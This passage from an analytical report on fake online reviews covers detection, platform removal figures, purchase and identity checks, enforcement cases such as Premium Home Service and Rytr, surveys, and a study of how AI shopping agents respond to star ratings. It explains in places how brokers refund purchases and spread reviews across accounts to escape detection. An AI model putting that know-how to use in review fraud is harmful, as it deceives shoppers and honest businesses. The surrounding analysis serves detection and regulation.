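A language model that writes flawless reviews doesn't change who reviewed which product, so the network measures would work as well as before, and so would checks on shared devices and timing. The model based on words would presumably get worse.

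AI agents that maintain an account's history and space out its posts would make account age and bursts of posts less informative. They could also help a broker run more accounts, each with fewer fake reviews. With a pool of 160,000 reviewers instead of 16,000, the average product in the earlier example would share reviewers with about four others instead of 37. But on a marketplace, each account would still need a payment method and a delivery address. Spreading reviews over many accounts is much cheaper on an open site, so network detection is likely to weaken there first.

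Newer methods also depend on reused accounts. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) combines distorted ratings with signs that the same accounts keep taking part, and it applies to persistent campaigns whose identities a platform can link. Detection is also difficult for new products because they have few reviews to connect. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that groups organised in private channels can quickly dominate a product's first reviews.

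Links between accounts also take time to build up, since a recruit stands out only after she has reviewed several suspicious products. This may be one reason Amazon has been slow to delete fake reviews. On average, it deleted a campaign's reviews more than 100 days after the campaign began, according to UCLA Anderson Review's report on the Facebook recruitment research.

### What the platforms report

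Five large platforms publish counts of the reviews they stop. The figures for Amazon and Yelp come from the companies' own announcements, and those for Google Maps come from Samantaray's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (2026). Trustpilot's figures come from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) and Business Quarter. Tripadvisor's latest figures are for 2024 because it publishes its report every two years, according to Travel Industry Today's *IN TRIPADVISOR WE TRUST*. Its total submissions come from AllMind AI's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, and its other figures come from 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025). A dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives.

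| Platform and year | Reviews submitted | Blocked or removed | Caught automatically | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | – | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | – | – |
| Google Maps, 2025 | – (over 1 billion published) | Over 292 million that broke its policies | – | – |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million fakes | 7.3% of submissions rejected | 214,000 |
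| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million fakes | 91% of removals | – |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million | 11% removed by staff or through account closures | Another 17% "not recommended" | Nearly 500,000 |

The columns are not directly comparable. Google's total covers every kind of policy violation, including abuse and spam. Yelp keeps reviews that its software doesn't recommend on a separate page, while the other 11 per cent disappear. Amazon gave a more precise figure for 2024, when it blocked more than 275 million suspected fakes, but we can't calculate a share without the number of reviews submitted.

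Yelp judged about 2.3 per cent of its submitted reviews to be AI-written, and Tripadvisor put its share at 0.7 per cent. These figures exclude AI-written reviews that the companies did not recognise. Even if all 214,000 that Tripadvisor identified had been fake, they would equal only 8 per cent of the 2.7 million fakes it removed. Tripadvisor attributed 54 per cent of the fraud to businesses and their staff praising themselves.

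### Why removals don't measure fraud

As with Yelp's filter, the number of removals depends on both the number of fakes and the platform's errors. Trustpilot removed 7.4 per cent of submissions in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2025. Assuming it removed no genuine reviews, this could mean that 12 per cent of submissions were fake in both years and that Trustpilot went from catching 62 per cent of them to catching 92 per cent. It could equally mean that Trustpilot caught 80 per cent of fakes in both years, while fakes rose from about 9 to 14 per cent of submissions.

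Companies tend to explain rising removals in whichever way suits them. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* presents an earlier rise, from 6.1 per cent in 2023, as a sign of improving technology. When Trustpilot announced the 2025 figure, it warned that "bad actors" were using AI to expand their operations. Both explanations may be correct, but the removal counts don't show how much each contributed.

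Tripadvisor removed 2 million fake reviews in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024, yet PhocusWire reports that the company also cited a 34 per cent fall in attempts to post them. If attempts did fall, Tripadvisor must have caught a larger share or counted more kinds of review as fake. AllMind AI attributes much of the increase in removals since 2022 to better detection of incentivised and paid reviews.

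The share of Yelp reviews removed by staff or through account closures rose from 3 per cent in 2024, as Yelp reported at the time, to 11 per cent in 2025, but much of the increase may have had nothing to do with businesses buying reviews. When Yelp closes an account for abuse, it also removes the account's reviews. It closed 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and nearly 890,000 of them belonged to scams involving fake airline phone support.

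A large number of removals doesn't show that the remaining reviews are reliable either. About 62 million of the reviews submitted to Trustpilot in 2025 stayed up. If all 7.8 million removed reviews were fake, and so were 1 per cent of those that stayed up, about 7 per cent of the fakes would have escaped removal. If 10 per cent of those that stayed up were fake, the figure would be 44 per cent, with the same published number of removals. Communications of the ACM describes a similarly wide range of estimates for Amazon, which has put the inauthentic share of its reviews below 1 per cent, while independent monitors have put it above 20 per cent.

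Trustpilot's 91 per cent automation rate is the share of removals made by software rather than staff, not the share that were correct.

Auditing random samples of both published and removed reviews would be much more informative. The first audit would estimate how many fakes the platform had missed, and the second how many honest reviews it had wrongly removed. Osborne wants regulators to require reporting from platforms, and these two error rates would be the most useful things to report.

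### Tests by outsiders

In its undercover investigation of brokers, Which? bought reviews for a company it had made up. One reviewer wrote in French that the company and its reviews were fake, and gave it five stars. A second account posted the same text within two days. Another hired reviewer had praised a business that already had a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour but still scored 4.9. Ninety-one per cent of that business's five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else.

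Which? says the platforms removed more than a thousand reviews as a result of the investigation. The test can't be used to estimate what share of fake reviews stay up across a whole site, but it shows that platforms missed fakes with obvious warning signs in both the text and the accounts, a failure that better language models don't explain.

*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* presents a method for detecting recruited reviewers on Amazon using only public data. The method found 92.2 per cent of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had identified separately. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products the researchers had seen in Facebook broker groups. When applied to Amazon reviews up to 2023, the method placed nearly 20 per cent of five-star reviews within a network that looked like coordinated recruitment.

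If about 60 per cent of Amazon reviews have five stars, as in Pangram's sample, that would be roughly 11 or 12 per cent of all reviews, close to the earlier one-in-ten estimate. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both methods were checked or trained on Facebook recruitment data. A review inside such a network isn't necessarily fake, because an honest customer can buy several products whose sellers happen to recruit reviewers.

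### Honest reviews that disappear

Platforms could catch more fakes by removing reviews on weaker evidence, but they would also remove more honest ones. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Trustpilot would wrongly remove 620,000 of 62 million honest reviews a year, about 8 per cent of its reported removals.

Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, describes a study by Reviewflowz, which sells review management software. The company checked 9,048 Google Maps profiles of randomly chosen businesses in the United States and Europe every morning for two weeks in August 2026. Of the new reviews, 1.95 per cent disappeared within seven days. One-star reviews, reviews by first-time reviewers and reviews on profiles with near-perfect ratings were the most likely to disappear. The study does not show whether Google was right to remove them.

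A rival who attacks a business from a new account fits that description, but so does an honest customer whose first review is a complaint. If Google removes many honest complaints, ratings will rise even without any fake praise. The study could count only reviews that had appeared publicly. In 2025, Google blocked or removed roughly one review for every three or four it published, so it probably makes most of these decisions before an outsider could see the review.

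Tripadvisor itself has provided better evidence that honest reviews are disappearing from its site. Its head of trust and safety, Becky Foley, told NBC DFW that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want more polished writing. Tripadvisor removes them anyway. If Foley is right and the 214,000 removals in 2024 were typical, more than 107,000 of the removed reviews described real trips.

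Yelp's rules can also work against honest reviewers. In 2025 the company made its software less likely to recommend reviews without enough detail about the customer's experience. A truthful review such as "Fixed the boiler, fair price" may not meet that standard. A language model could add the missing detail in seconds, but Yelp forbids reviewers to use one.

The penalty matters as much as the detector's accuracy. He and colleagues argue that Amazon should target the sellers who buy reviews, but they warn against automatic bans because a wrongly banned seller loses a great deal, and a malicious seller could buy fake five-star reviews for a rival to get the rival banned. They suggest making suspected products less visible in search results, enough to cancel the gain from fake reviews. Tripadvisor already does something similar. NBC DFW reports that the site lowers a business's ranking for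 a year if it breaks the rules, and puts a red badge on repeat offenders.

### What verification adds to the cost of a fake

A platform can restrict who may write a review instead of judging each review after it arrives. These restrictions differ in how much they cost a faker and how much they burden honest customers.

| Check | Added cost for a faker | Honest people it excludes | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
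| Purchase on the site | Product and platform fee for the seller's own item, or the full price of a rival's | Gift recipients and people who bought elsewhere | Low, since the site already has the record |
| Booking through the site | Commission, plus the value of a room the hotel could have sold | Walk-in guests, people who booked elsewhere and often the booker's companions | Low, though it ties a public review to a stay |
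| Uploaded receipt | Little, unless the platform can check it with someone other than the seller | Customers who paid cash or threw the receipt away | Moderate, since a receipt can show other purchases and card details |
| Identity document | The cooperation of a real person, spread over all of that person's reviews | People without documents and those who fear retaliation | High |

As with purchases on Amazon, requiring a booking makes it much more expensive for a hotel to attack a rival than to praise itself. If a hotel owner has a friend book a £100 room through a site that charges 15 per cent commission and then refunds her, the review costs £15, provided the room would otherwise have been empty. A fake complaint about the hotel next door costs the full £100, of which the rival keeps £85. This is one reason verified reviews protect better against false complaints than against false praise.

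Receipts could help verify purchases from restaurants, dentists and builders, whose customers rarely pay through a review site. But the business issues the receipts, so an owner who wants fake reviews can supply real ones. A photograph of a receipt is also weak evidence now that software can produce a convincing image. A payment company's record would be harder to fake, but it would reveal more about the customer's spending to the review site.

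An identity check adds a cost for each account, not for each review. If getting an account through the check costs a broker $5, that adds $5 to the cost of a fake review when the account posts only one, but 10 cents per review when it posts fifty. The check also burdens honest reviewers most. A patient may be willing to warn others about a clinic only if the clinic can't find out who she is. Even if the site promises not to publish names, a court may order it to hand them over, along with any passport scans it has collected. Yelp avoided producing personal information for 99 per cent of the American accounts that were the subject of legal demands in 2025, but a less determined company might disclose it more often.

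### Brokers who refund real purchases

Amazon's experience suggests that requiring a purchase for every review would not eliminate fake ones. The recruits from the Facebook groups, who were later refunded, bought the product to get the "verified purchase" label, as UCLA Anderson Review notes. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* places about one in eight verified five-star reviews within the networks that look like recruitment, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. The label is therefore somewhat useful to shoppers, but they still have good reason to doubt a glowing verified review.

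Amazon can't easily see the refund, because the seller sends it through PayPal and the sale looks like any other. The offer also usually appears on another company's service. In 2025 Yelp found more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals trying to trade or pay for reviews, and sent over 1,020 reports to sites such as Facebook, Instagram and Craigslist, which acted on 60 per cent of them. Amazon, Tripadvisor, Trustpilot and several travel companies now exchange information about brokers through the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, which could help a site recognise a campaign that began on another.

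Purchase and identity checks are more effective when a platform combines them with network detection. Requiring a purchase makes each fake review cost more, and limiting how many accounts one person can open forces brokers to reuse accounts. The more products those accounts review, the more connections the platform can find. Checking phone numbers or payment cards can partly enforce that limit without asking honest customers for a passport.

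## What the law forbids and what enforcement has done

A platform can delete a broker's reviews and close its accounts, but only a regulator or a court can fine the broker. In the United States, the FTC is mainly responsible for this enforcement, and its rule specifically on fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024.

### The American rule

Fake reviews were already illegal in the United States because the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, but the FTC had no quick way to make offenders pay. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court had ruled that the agency could not use one of its main routes through the courts to recover customers' money, which left it with a slower, two-step process. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024; 16 CFR Part 465) lets the agency seek both refunds and civil penalties in a single case. The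 commissioners adopted the rule unanimously (Gennaro, 2025, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*).

The rule bans businesses from creating or selling reviews that mislead readers about whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A star rating counts as a review even if it has no text. The rule also bans paying for reviews that express a particular opinion, hiding an insider's connection to the business, and presenting a site the seller controls as an independent source of reviews. A business also can't threaten critics with groundless lawsuits, or claim to show all its reviews while hiding the bad ones. In one investigation, the FTC learned of more than 4,500 merchants that automatically published only four- and five-star reviews.

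The ban on paying for an opinion matters most for the Facebook refund trade, where reviewers are real people who have bought the product. It may be hard to prove that a reviewer didn't like the product, but the FTC doesn't have to if the seller made the refund conditional on a five-star review.

The FTC had also planned to ban sellers from attaching one product's reviews to a substantially different product, a practice the CMA calls catalogue abuse. The FTC dropped the ban because it could not resolve objections to the proposed definition of "substantially different".

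The rule applies to businesses, including individuals who sell products or services. The FTC explained that this includes review brokers, advertising agencies, reputation management firms and people who write reviews as a business. Customers who write honest reviews are not liable, even if somebody paid them. A recruit who posts one false review for a free product probably isn't a business, so in practice the rule is aimed at the people who organise the trade.

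**Knowledge and liability.** A business that writes or sells fake reviews can break the FTC's Consumer Review Rule even if it didn't know they were fake. A business that buys them, or gets them from its staff or their close relatives, is liable only if it knew or should have known they were fake. It has no general duty to investigate. If it hires an agency to hand out free samples, it doesn't have to check every resulting review. But it should look into reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, appear in a sudden burst or describe the wrong product. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) warns that the FTC will hold companies responsible for fake reviews posted by their agencies, whatever the contract says.

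To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive or unfair and violated the rule, or that the circumstances implied it knew.

The FTC's rule on fake reviews doesn't mention AI, and the legal test is the same whether a person or a program wrote the text. A customer who uses AI to help describe his own vacuum cleaner doesn't break the rule, but a restaurant owner who types his own fake customer review does. The FTC did cite reports about AI writing tools as part of its evidence that fake reviews were common. The first draft of the rule would have banned testimonials by someone who "does not exist". The FTC narrowed this to material misrepresentations, partly to avoid banning virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that promote products.

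The FTC's advice on scripted testimonials is also useful for AI drafts. A business that supplies the words should have a reasonable basis for believing they are true of the person who will sign them. As an example, the agency cited its allegation that Google gave radio presenters a standard script about a smartphone and refused to send them the phone. A law firm that sends every client the same glowing AI-written draft would be taking a similar risk.

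**Incentivised reviews.** Businesses may still pay for reviews if the payment doesn't depend, even implicitly, on the opinion expressed. AmeriFreight offered past customers a chance at a $100 monthly award for the review with the "most captivating subject line and best content", which the FTC took as a hint that only praise would win. The rule doesn't require ordinary customers to disclose a payment, but the agency's separate Endorsement Guides call for it. The eBay experiment suggests that even a lawful payment can bias the rating.

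A platform is not liable for fake reviews it merely hosts, even if it asks customers to post reviews and averages their star ratings. It loses that protection for reviews it writes or buys itself. During the consultation, commenters asked the FTC to make platforms verify identities, require proof of purchase or take reasonable measures against fraud. The agency declined because it had aimed the rule at those responsible for clearly deceptive conduct, but it added that platforms still bear "significant responsibility" for fighting fakes.

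The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC published the rule and $53,088 in FTC letters of December 2025. *Seeing Stars* (National Law Review, May 2026) still put it at over $53,000. If each fake review counted as one violation, 29 of them could cost a business up to $1.54 million. But courts decide how to count violations and may set a much lower amount for each.

### The first cases

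The FTC made little use of the rule for more than a year. It first cited the rule in a case against Growth Cave, which it called a "business opportunity and credit repair scam". According to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025), the case was mainly about false earnings claims. The FTC cited the rule because the company had allegedly circulated testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked there.

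On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies, which it didn't name. Mondaq (2025) reports that the letters were based on consumer complaints. The published template gives the example of a company that rewarded employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, some of whom had never used its services. Recipients had five business days to describe how they would comply. A letter is not a finding that a company broke the rule, and without the names outsiders can't check whether the companies' reviews changed afterwards.

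In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helped children and teenagers grow taller. The FTC mainly objected to the health claims, but according to the National Law Review, it also alleged that the company had offered customers incentives for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and praised itself through invented social media profiles. The agency identified conduct from after the rule took effect, which it needed to do to rely on the rule.

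### Premium Home Service

Fake reviews were much more central to a case filed on 11 May 2026. The Justice Department, acting on a referral from the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that sold home repairs, and its owner, Yosef Bernath. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) contains allegations, not court findings, but it describes in unusual detail how such a scheme works.

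The government alleges that the company had pretended to be thousands of local repair firms since at least 2018. It made up names such as Levine Heating and Cooling and gave each firm an address near the customers it wanted. It listed one Texas electrician at the address of a doughnut shop and an Illinois heating firm at the fountain in a town square. The Department of Justice says there were more than 15,000 fake profiles on Google Search and Maps.

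Customers who rang one of these firms usually reached a call centre abroad, which charged a fee, typically between $49 and $149, for a visit or a year's membership. The company then looked for a contractor willing to do the job, but sometimes nobody came. One man found the basement wall hot and smoking after a supposed repair to his heating thermostat. The company allegedly took tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 people.

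The invented firms had reviews from invented customers. A reviewer named Lance Smith posted 29 five-star reviews of electrical contractors in different cities around January 2024. Premium Home Service had made up all 29 contractors, and its customer records contained no Lance Smith. His reviews of firms in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Texas all described the team as "highly skilled", and in one reply a supposed owner thanked him as "James". Another reviewer, "katie bug", praised heating firms in four cities at about the same time.

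The profiles of two fake customers, "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", used photographs of a professor in North Carolina and a former executive in Virginia. Of the 42 reviews of a vent-cleaning firm supposedly in Pennsylvania, 16 came from accounts with email addresses in Peru, Thailand or Kenya. The company's own app had 142 reviews in Google's app store, including 61 five-star reviews from accounts apparently created in the same month. Twelve of those 61 came from accounts created at a single internet address.

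Real customers often left one-star reviews, but the fake reviews outnumbered them. One of the invented firms, Adani Electrical Services, had 37 reviews and an average of 4.1 stars, which could come from about 29 five-star reviews and eight one-star reviews. A customer of another firm posted a complaint so that others would see it at the top of the page, then watched a handful of new five-star reviews appear above it.

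The company admits that it used outside firms to write, change or remove reviews, and that it knew some of their reviews "were not legitimately produced by customers". This admission could help the government show that the company knowingly bought fake reviews.

The timing of the evidence is a weakness. Every fake review that the complaint gives a date for is from December 2023 or January 2024, before the rule existed. The older ban on deception covers these reviews, but the rule's penalties can apply only to reviews from 21 October 2024 onwards. The government says the company carried on after receiving a formal demand for information in February 2024, but gives no examples of later reviews.

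The government relied on customer records, stolen photographs, email addresses and account histories, much the same kind of evidence that platforms use in behavioural detection. It did not need to find out whether a chatbot wrote "Their team is highly skilled, punctual, and provides exceptional service", and the complaint does not allege that one did. The sentence sounds like a chatbot's work, but a person filling in a template with the names of different firms would produce much the same thing.

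### Digital Forensics Corporation

In October 2026 the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation and related companies, which sold help to victims of "sextortion", the threat to publish someone's sexual images unless they pay. The FTC obtained a court order temporarily halting the business (FTC, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* that the companies took at least $60 million and mostly failed to deliver what they had promised.

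They also allegedly filled their own websites with fake praise and hired Uber drivers to post testimonials with staged photographs. Customers who wanted to complain were sent to a fake copy of the website of the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about companies. Others received partial refunds tied to agreements not to criticise the business, as a way to get bad reviews taken down.

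Johnson names the FTC Act and the Telemarketing Act as the laws in the case, but not the review rule. The rule would cover the invented testimonials, but it would be less useful against the refunds, because its ban on suppressing reviews covers threats, intimidation, false accusations and misleading displays, and doesn't mention paying a customer to delete a complaint.

AI-written reviews don't appear in the published accounts of the Growth Cave, TruHeight and Digital Forensics cases either. They mention undisclosed employees, invented profiles and paid drivers. The absence of AI-written reviews is poor evidence about how often businesses use language models to write fake reviews, since a prosecutor gains little from proving that a machine wrote a review that is false anyway.

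### Rytr and the makers of writing tools

Authorship mattered in the FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool for generating reviews. The agency argued that the tool added specific details the user had not supplied, so anyone who posted its output would be making false claims. One subscriber had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services.

The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive and of an unfair practice that, in the FTC summary, was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews". The commissioners voted 3–2 to approve a final order that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

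The subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews of removal firms could not have had that many real experiences with them, so an innocent explanation is hard to find. But DLA Piper points out that the FTC never alleged that any review from Rytr had appeared online. The two dissenting commissioners objected that the facts didn't amount to deception or unfairness, that honest customers could use the tool too, and that the case would burden AI innovation.

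In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside its order against Rytr. According to Mondaq, the commission found that the alleged facts did not show a violation of the FTC Act and that the order "unduly burdens innovation". The White House had told the agency that July to review its past orders for such burdens. The commission considered the same facts both times, but its membership had changed. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024, had become chairman, and Mark Meador, who cast the other vote, had not taken part in the original decision. Because Rytr had settled, no court ruled on either view, and a future commission could return to the earlier one.

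The FTC had good reason to withdraw such a broad ban, since it had no evidence that anyone had posted the reviews. But the original complaint identified a real difference between a tool that invents an experience, turning "kettle, five stars" into an account of a month's use, and one that asks the customer what happened and puts her answers into words. Liability would make more sense if it depended on that difference, and on whether the toolmaker sought customers who wanted fake reviews, than on whether a tool can write reviews at all.

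The review rule probably doesn't apply to a company that only generates drafts, because the rule defines a consumer review as something a customer, or a supposed customer, has submitted and a site has published. A company that also posts the drafts is selling fake reviews like any other broker. Even a permanent ban on Rytr's tool would have done little to raise the cost of a fake review, because a general chatbot can write one for a fraction of a cent.

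### Britain, the European Union and Canada

British law requires more of platforms. Under the consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect in April 2025, anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes off the site and remove those that get through. The provisions also ban submitting or commissioning fake reviews, hiding that a review was incentivised, and selling services that help businesses do these things.

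The Act also lets the CMA decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the CMA had to go to court. A platform can miss some fakes without breaking the law. If it ignores obvious ones, it could be in breach in the UK, though not under the American rule.

Google gave the CMA formal commitments, known as undertakings, in January 2025, and Amazon did so in June. These ended investigations begun in 2021 under the older law. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used fake reviews and to stop those businesses from receiving new reviews. Amazon agreed to strengthen its systems against fake reviews and catalogue abuse, and to penalise the sellers and reviewers responsible, with bans if necessary. These penalties could affect overseas sellers that would ignore a fine.

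In October 2026 Osborne wrote that the CMA had launched several investigations into "some of the largest players", though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The European Union relies more on disclosure. Since May 2022, its consumer law has required businesses that show customer reviews to explain whether and how they make sure the reviews come from people who bought or used the product. A site that does no checking can comply by saying so, but one that claims its reviewers are real customers must have taken reasonable steps to check. EU law also bans posting or commissioning false reviews. The disclosure rule is easy to meet and helps shoppers who look for the explanation, but it does little for those who look only at the stars.

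The European Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act to address problems such as manipulative website design and misleading influencer marketing. Until such an act becomes law, the existing rules on reviews apply.

In October 2026, Canada's Competition Bureau was still investigating Amazon's marketing practices for reviews and ratings, and had made no finding against the company. Osborne argues that Canada needs new anti-fraud legislation that also covers social networks, with stricter blocks on search terms and better checks on advertisers. Such a law would address how sellers recruit reviewers, which Amazon can't control.

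### Who is liable

The table compares the main duties in the three places with specific laws on reviews.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller that buys fakes** | Liable if it knew or should have known | Liable for commissioning them | Liable for commissioning them |
| **Broker** | Liable for writing or selling them | Liable for submitting them or helping businesses to | Liable for submitting or commissioning them |
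| **Maker of a writing tool** | Unsettled after Rytr, and drafts are probably outside the review rule | Could be liable if it offers businesses a service for producing fakes | No specific ban on review tools, but a separate duty to mark generated text |
| **Platform** | Not liable for merely hosting fakes | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them | Must explain whether and how it checks reviewers |

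Liability is clearest for brokers, but they can be the hardest to find. A broker can work from another country under a false name and start again after losing its accounts. Sellers have a listing and usually a bank account to trace, although the Facebook study found that many of them are abroad too.

Platforms are much easier to find and can afford to pay, so the British approach gives regulators more leverage. It could also encourage platforms to delete too much if they risk a large fine for missing fakes but nothing for removing genuine reviews. Regulators could reduce that incentive by checking both kinds of error when they judge whether a platform's steps are reasonable.

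### Whether enforcement reduces fake reviews

The FTC expects its rule to deter fake reviews but has not measured whether it does. During the consultation, one commenter objected that the agency's estimate of the benefits assumed the rule would eliminate all losses from fake reviews, even though fakes are hard to trace. The FTC replied that difficulty in catching some offenders is no reason to do without a rule. That is a fair argument for having one, but it doesn't show how many businesses will obey it.

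None of the studies described here compares the number of fake reviews before and after a new law or prosecution. The individual cases aren't encouraging. Premium Home Service allegedly kept posting fakes after it knew the FTC was investigating, and the Facebook groups soon returned after Facebook deleted them. But these cases don't show how many other businesses stopped, or never started, because they feared a fine.

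Under the cost formula, a higher chance of being fined can raise the cost of a fake review far more than any plausible change in the price of text. In the earlier illustration of an open site, a lasting fake with free text cost $2, which included an expected penalty of 25 cents for each fake posted. If the fine were $5,000 per fake, less than a tenth of the American maximum, a one in 10,000 chance of being fined would make the expected penalty 50 cents per fake posted, and a lasting fake would cost $2.50. With a one in 100 chance, the expected penalty would be $50 and a lasting fake would cost about $100.

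The handful of cases in the rule's first two years suggests that most American businesses face a chance of enforcement nearer the low end, although they may believe it is higher. Publicity could therefore deter some of them even if the FTC brings few cases. The FTC's ten warning letters would have been more useful for this if the agency had named the recipients.

Because Google's undertakings apply to British businesses, researchers could measure the effect of penalties by comparing fake reviews of British plumbers or dentists with those of similar businesses in Ireland, before and after Google introduced the warnings. They would need to estimate the number of fakes independently, perhaps from links between reviewers, because Google's removal figures also depend on how strictly Google enforces its rules.

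## Surveys and simulations: how shoppers and AI assistants use reviews now

Most people still read reviews before they buy, whatever they think of them. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* cites Which? research in which 89 per cent of people said they did. It's harder to find out how much reviews affect what people choose. AI assistants also now read some reviews for them.

### What the surveys asked

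For the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2026), the polling company Ipsos telephoned representative samples of adults in 29 countries in November 2024, usually 1,000 in each. Of the EU respondents who had bought something online in the past year, 66 per cent had at least sometimes come across "consumer reviews that do not appear genuine". The Commission's *Key consumer data* page shortens this to 66 per cent experiencing "fake reviews", but respondents reported only their suspicions, which don't show how many reviews are fake.

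American polls seem to conflict on whether trust in reviews is rising. Omnisend, which sells marketing software, paid for a poll of more than 1,000 people in January 2026. Digital Commerce 360 reports that 84 per cent trusted online product reviews and 33 per cent trusted them more than they had two years earlier. According to CivicScience's *Gen Z Leads in Trusting Online Reviews*, which draws on 2025 polling, 39 per cent of Americans who read reviews trusted them less than they had five years earlier. Both results could be right, because each counts only the people whose trust moved in one direction, and a pollster can report either group as a trend.

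It's easy to say yes when asked only whether you trust reviews, and surveys that ask for a comparison find less trust. In *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026*, 49 per cent of 1,002 American adults trusted reviews as much as personal recommendations (Murphy, 2026). In a 2026 survey by Alchemer, a feedback software company, 36 per cent named reviews as their most trusted source when buying, 31 per cent named friends and family, and 15 per cent named AI recommendations. Yet 42 per cent suspected that the reviews they read were fake or AI-generated. McKinsey's *From likes to buys* similarly reports moderate trust in reviews and very low trust in AI answers.

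Murphy's survey is for BrightLocal, which sells tools for managing local listings and reviews. Some of the increases in the survey are surprisingly large. The share of people using AI tools to find local businesses rose from 6 to 45 per cent in a year, and the share who insist on at least 4.5 stars rose from 17 to 31 per cent. Changes in the questions or the panel could explain part of these increases.

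### Why stated trust is a poor measure

Shoppers can distrust reviews and still rely on them, because a star rating may be all they know about a product. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,188 American adults what would put them off an unfamiliar online shop. Fake-looking or overly positive reviews would deter 59 per cent, and having no reviews at all would deter 54 per cent. An honest new shop with no reviews could therefore put off more customers than a dishonest shop with convincing fakes.

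To measure how much weight shoppers give reviews, researchers need to see what shoppers will give up for a better rating. If a 4.2-star kettle costs £25 and a similar one with 4.7 stars costs £30, the share of shoppers who pay the extra £5 is more informative than the share who say they trust reviews. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where an extra half star was estimated to raise sales by about 5 per cent. The fake reviews in the mock shop also misled some participants who said they distrusted Amazon reviews, so distrust doesn't offer complete protection.

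People also misjudge what has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either customer reviews or an AI summary, and again after seeing the other. The researchers used real Amazon material but reversed the claims in some summaries.

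Both the reviews and the summaries changed participants' opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. What participants saw first tended to anchor their judgement, and only customer reviews could change an impression they had already formed. They said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, but often underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. Because they weren't spending any money, the effect on real purchases could be larger or smaller.

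The order matters because Amazon and Google put AI summaries above the individual reviews. In Murphy's survey, 82 per cent of people said they would read such a summary, and 23 per cent said they would be happy to decide from it alone.

### How many reviews become one recommendation

A language model writes a review summary by picking out common themes in a product's reviews and turning them into a paragraph. Amazon's summaries begin "Customers say". The summary saves time, but it hides who made each claim, when, and how many others agreed. If thirty paid reviewers and five real customers call a kettle quiet, the summary may say only that customers find it quiet. Wang and colleagues altered the summaries directly, so their experiment doesn't show how many fake reviews it would take to change one.

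A shopping assistant, which can draw on many sites, typically searches for the product the user wants, retrieves a limited number of pages or listings, and gives their text to a language model along with the user's request. The model then writes a recommendation, often a ranked list. Reviews can reach the model as star ratings, review counts, comments or articles based on reviews.

*Study of 800K AI Responses*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that review sites were the second most cited kind of source in AI answers. Brands with no Trustpilot profile had a median citation rate of 1 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for those with one to 13 reviews. Brands with profiles are probably better known to begin with, so the comparison doesn't establish the agency's conclusion that brands can gain trust just by setting up a profile.

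### AI shoppers and star ratings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop to test how AI models choose. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a page of eight products, copied from Amazon, and told each model to buy one for a typical person. The eight categories ranged from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

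They then estimated how much each feature affected the odds that a model would choose a product:

**New odds = old odds × exp(coefficient × change in the feature)**

The table applies the estimates to a product that each model initially chose 10 per cent of the time, which is odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. Claude's coefficient for star ratings was 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars multiplied the odds by exp(0.4913), or 1.63. That gives odds of 0.182 and a probability of 15.4 per cent.

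| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
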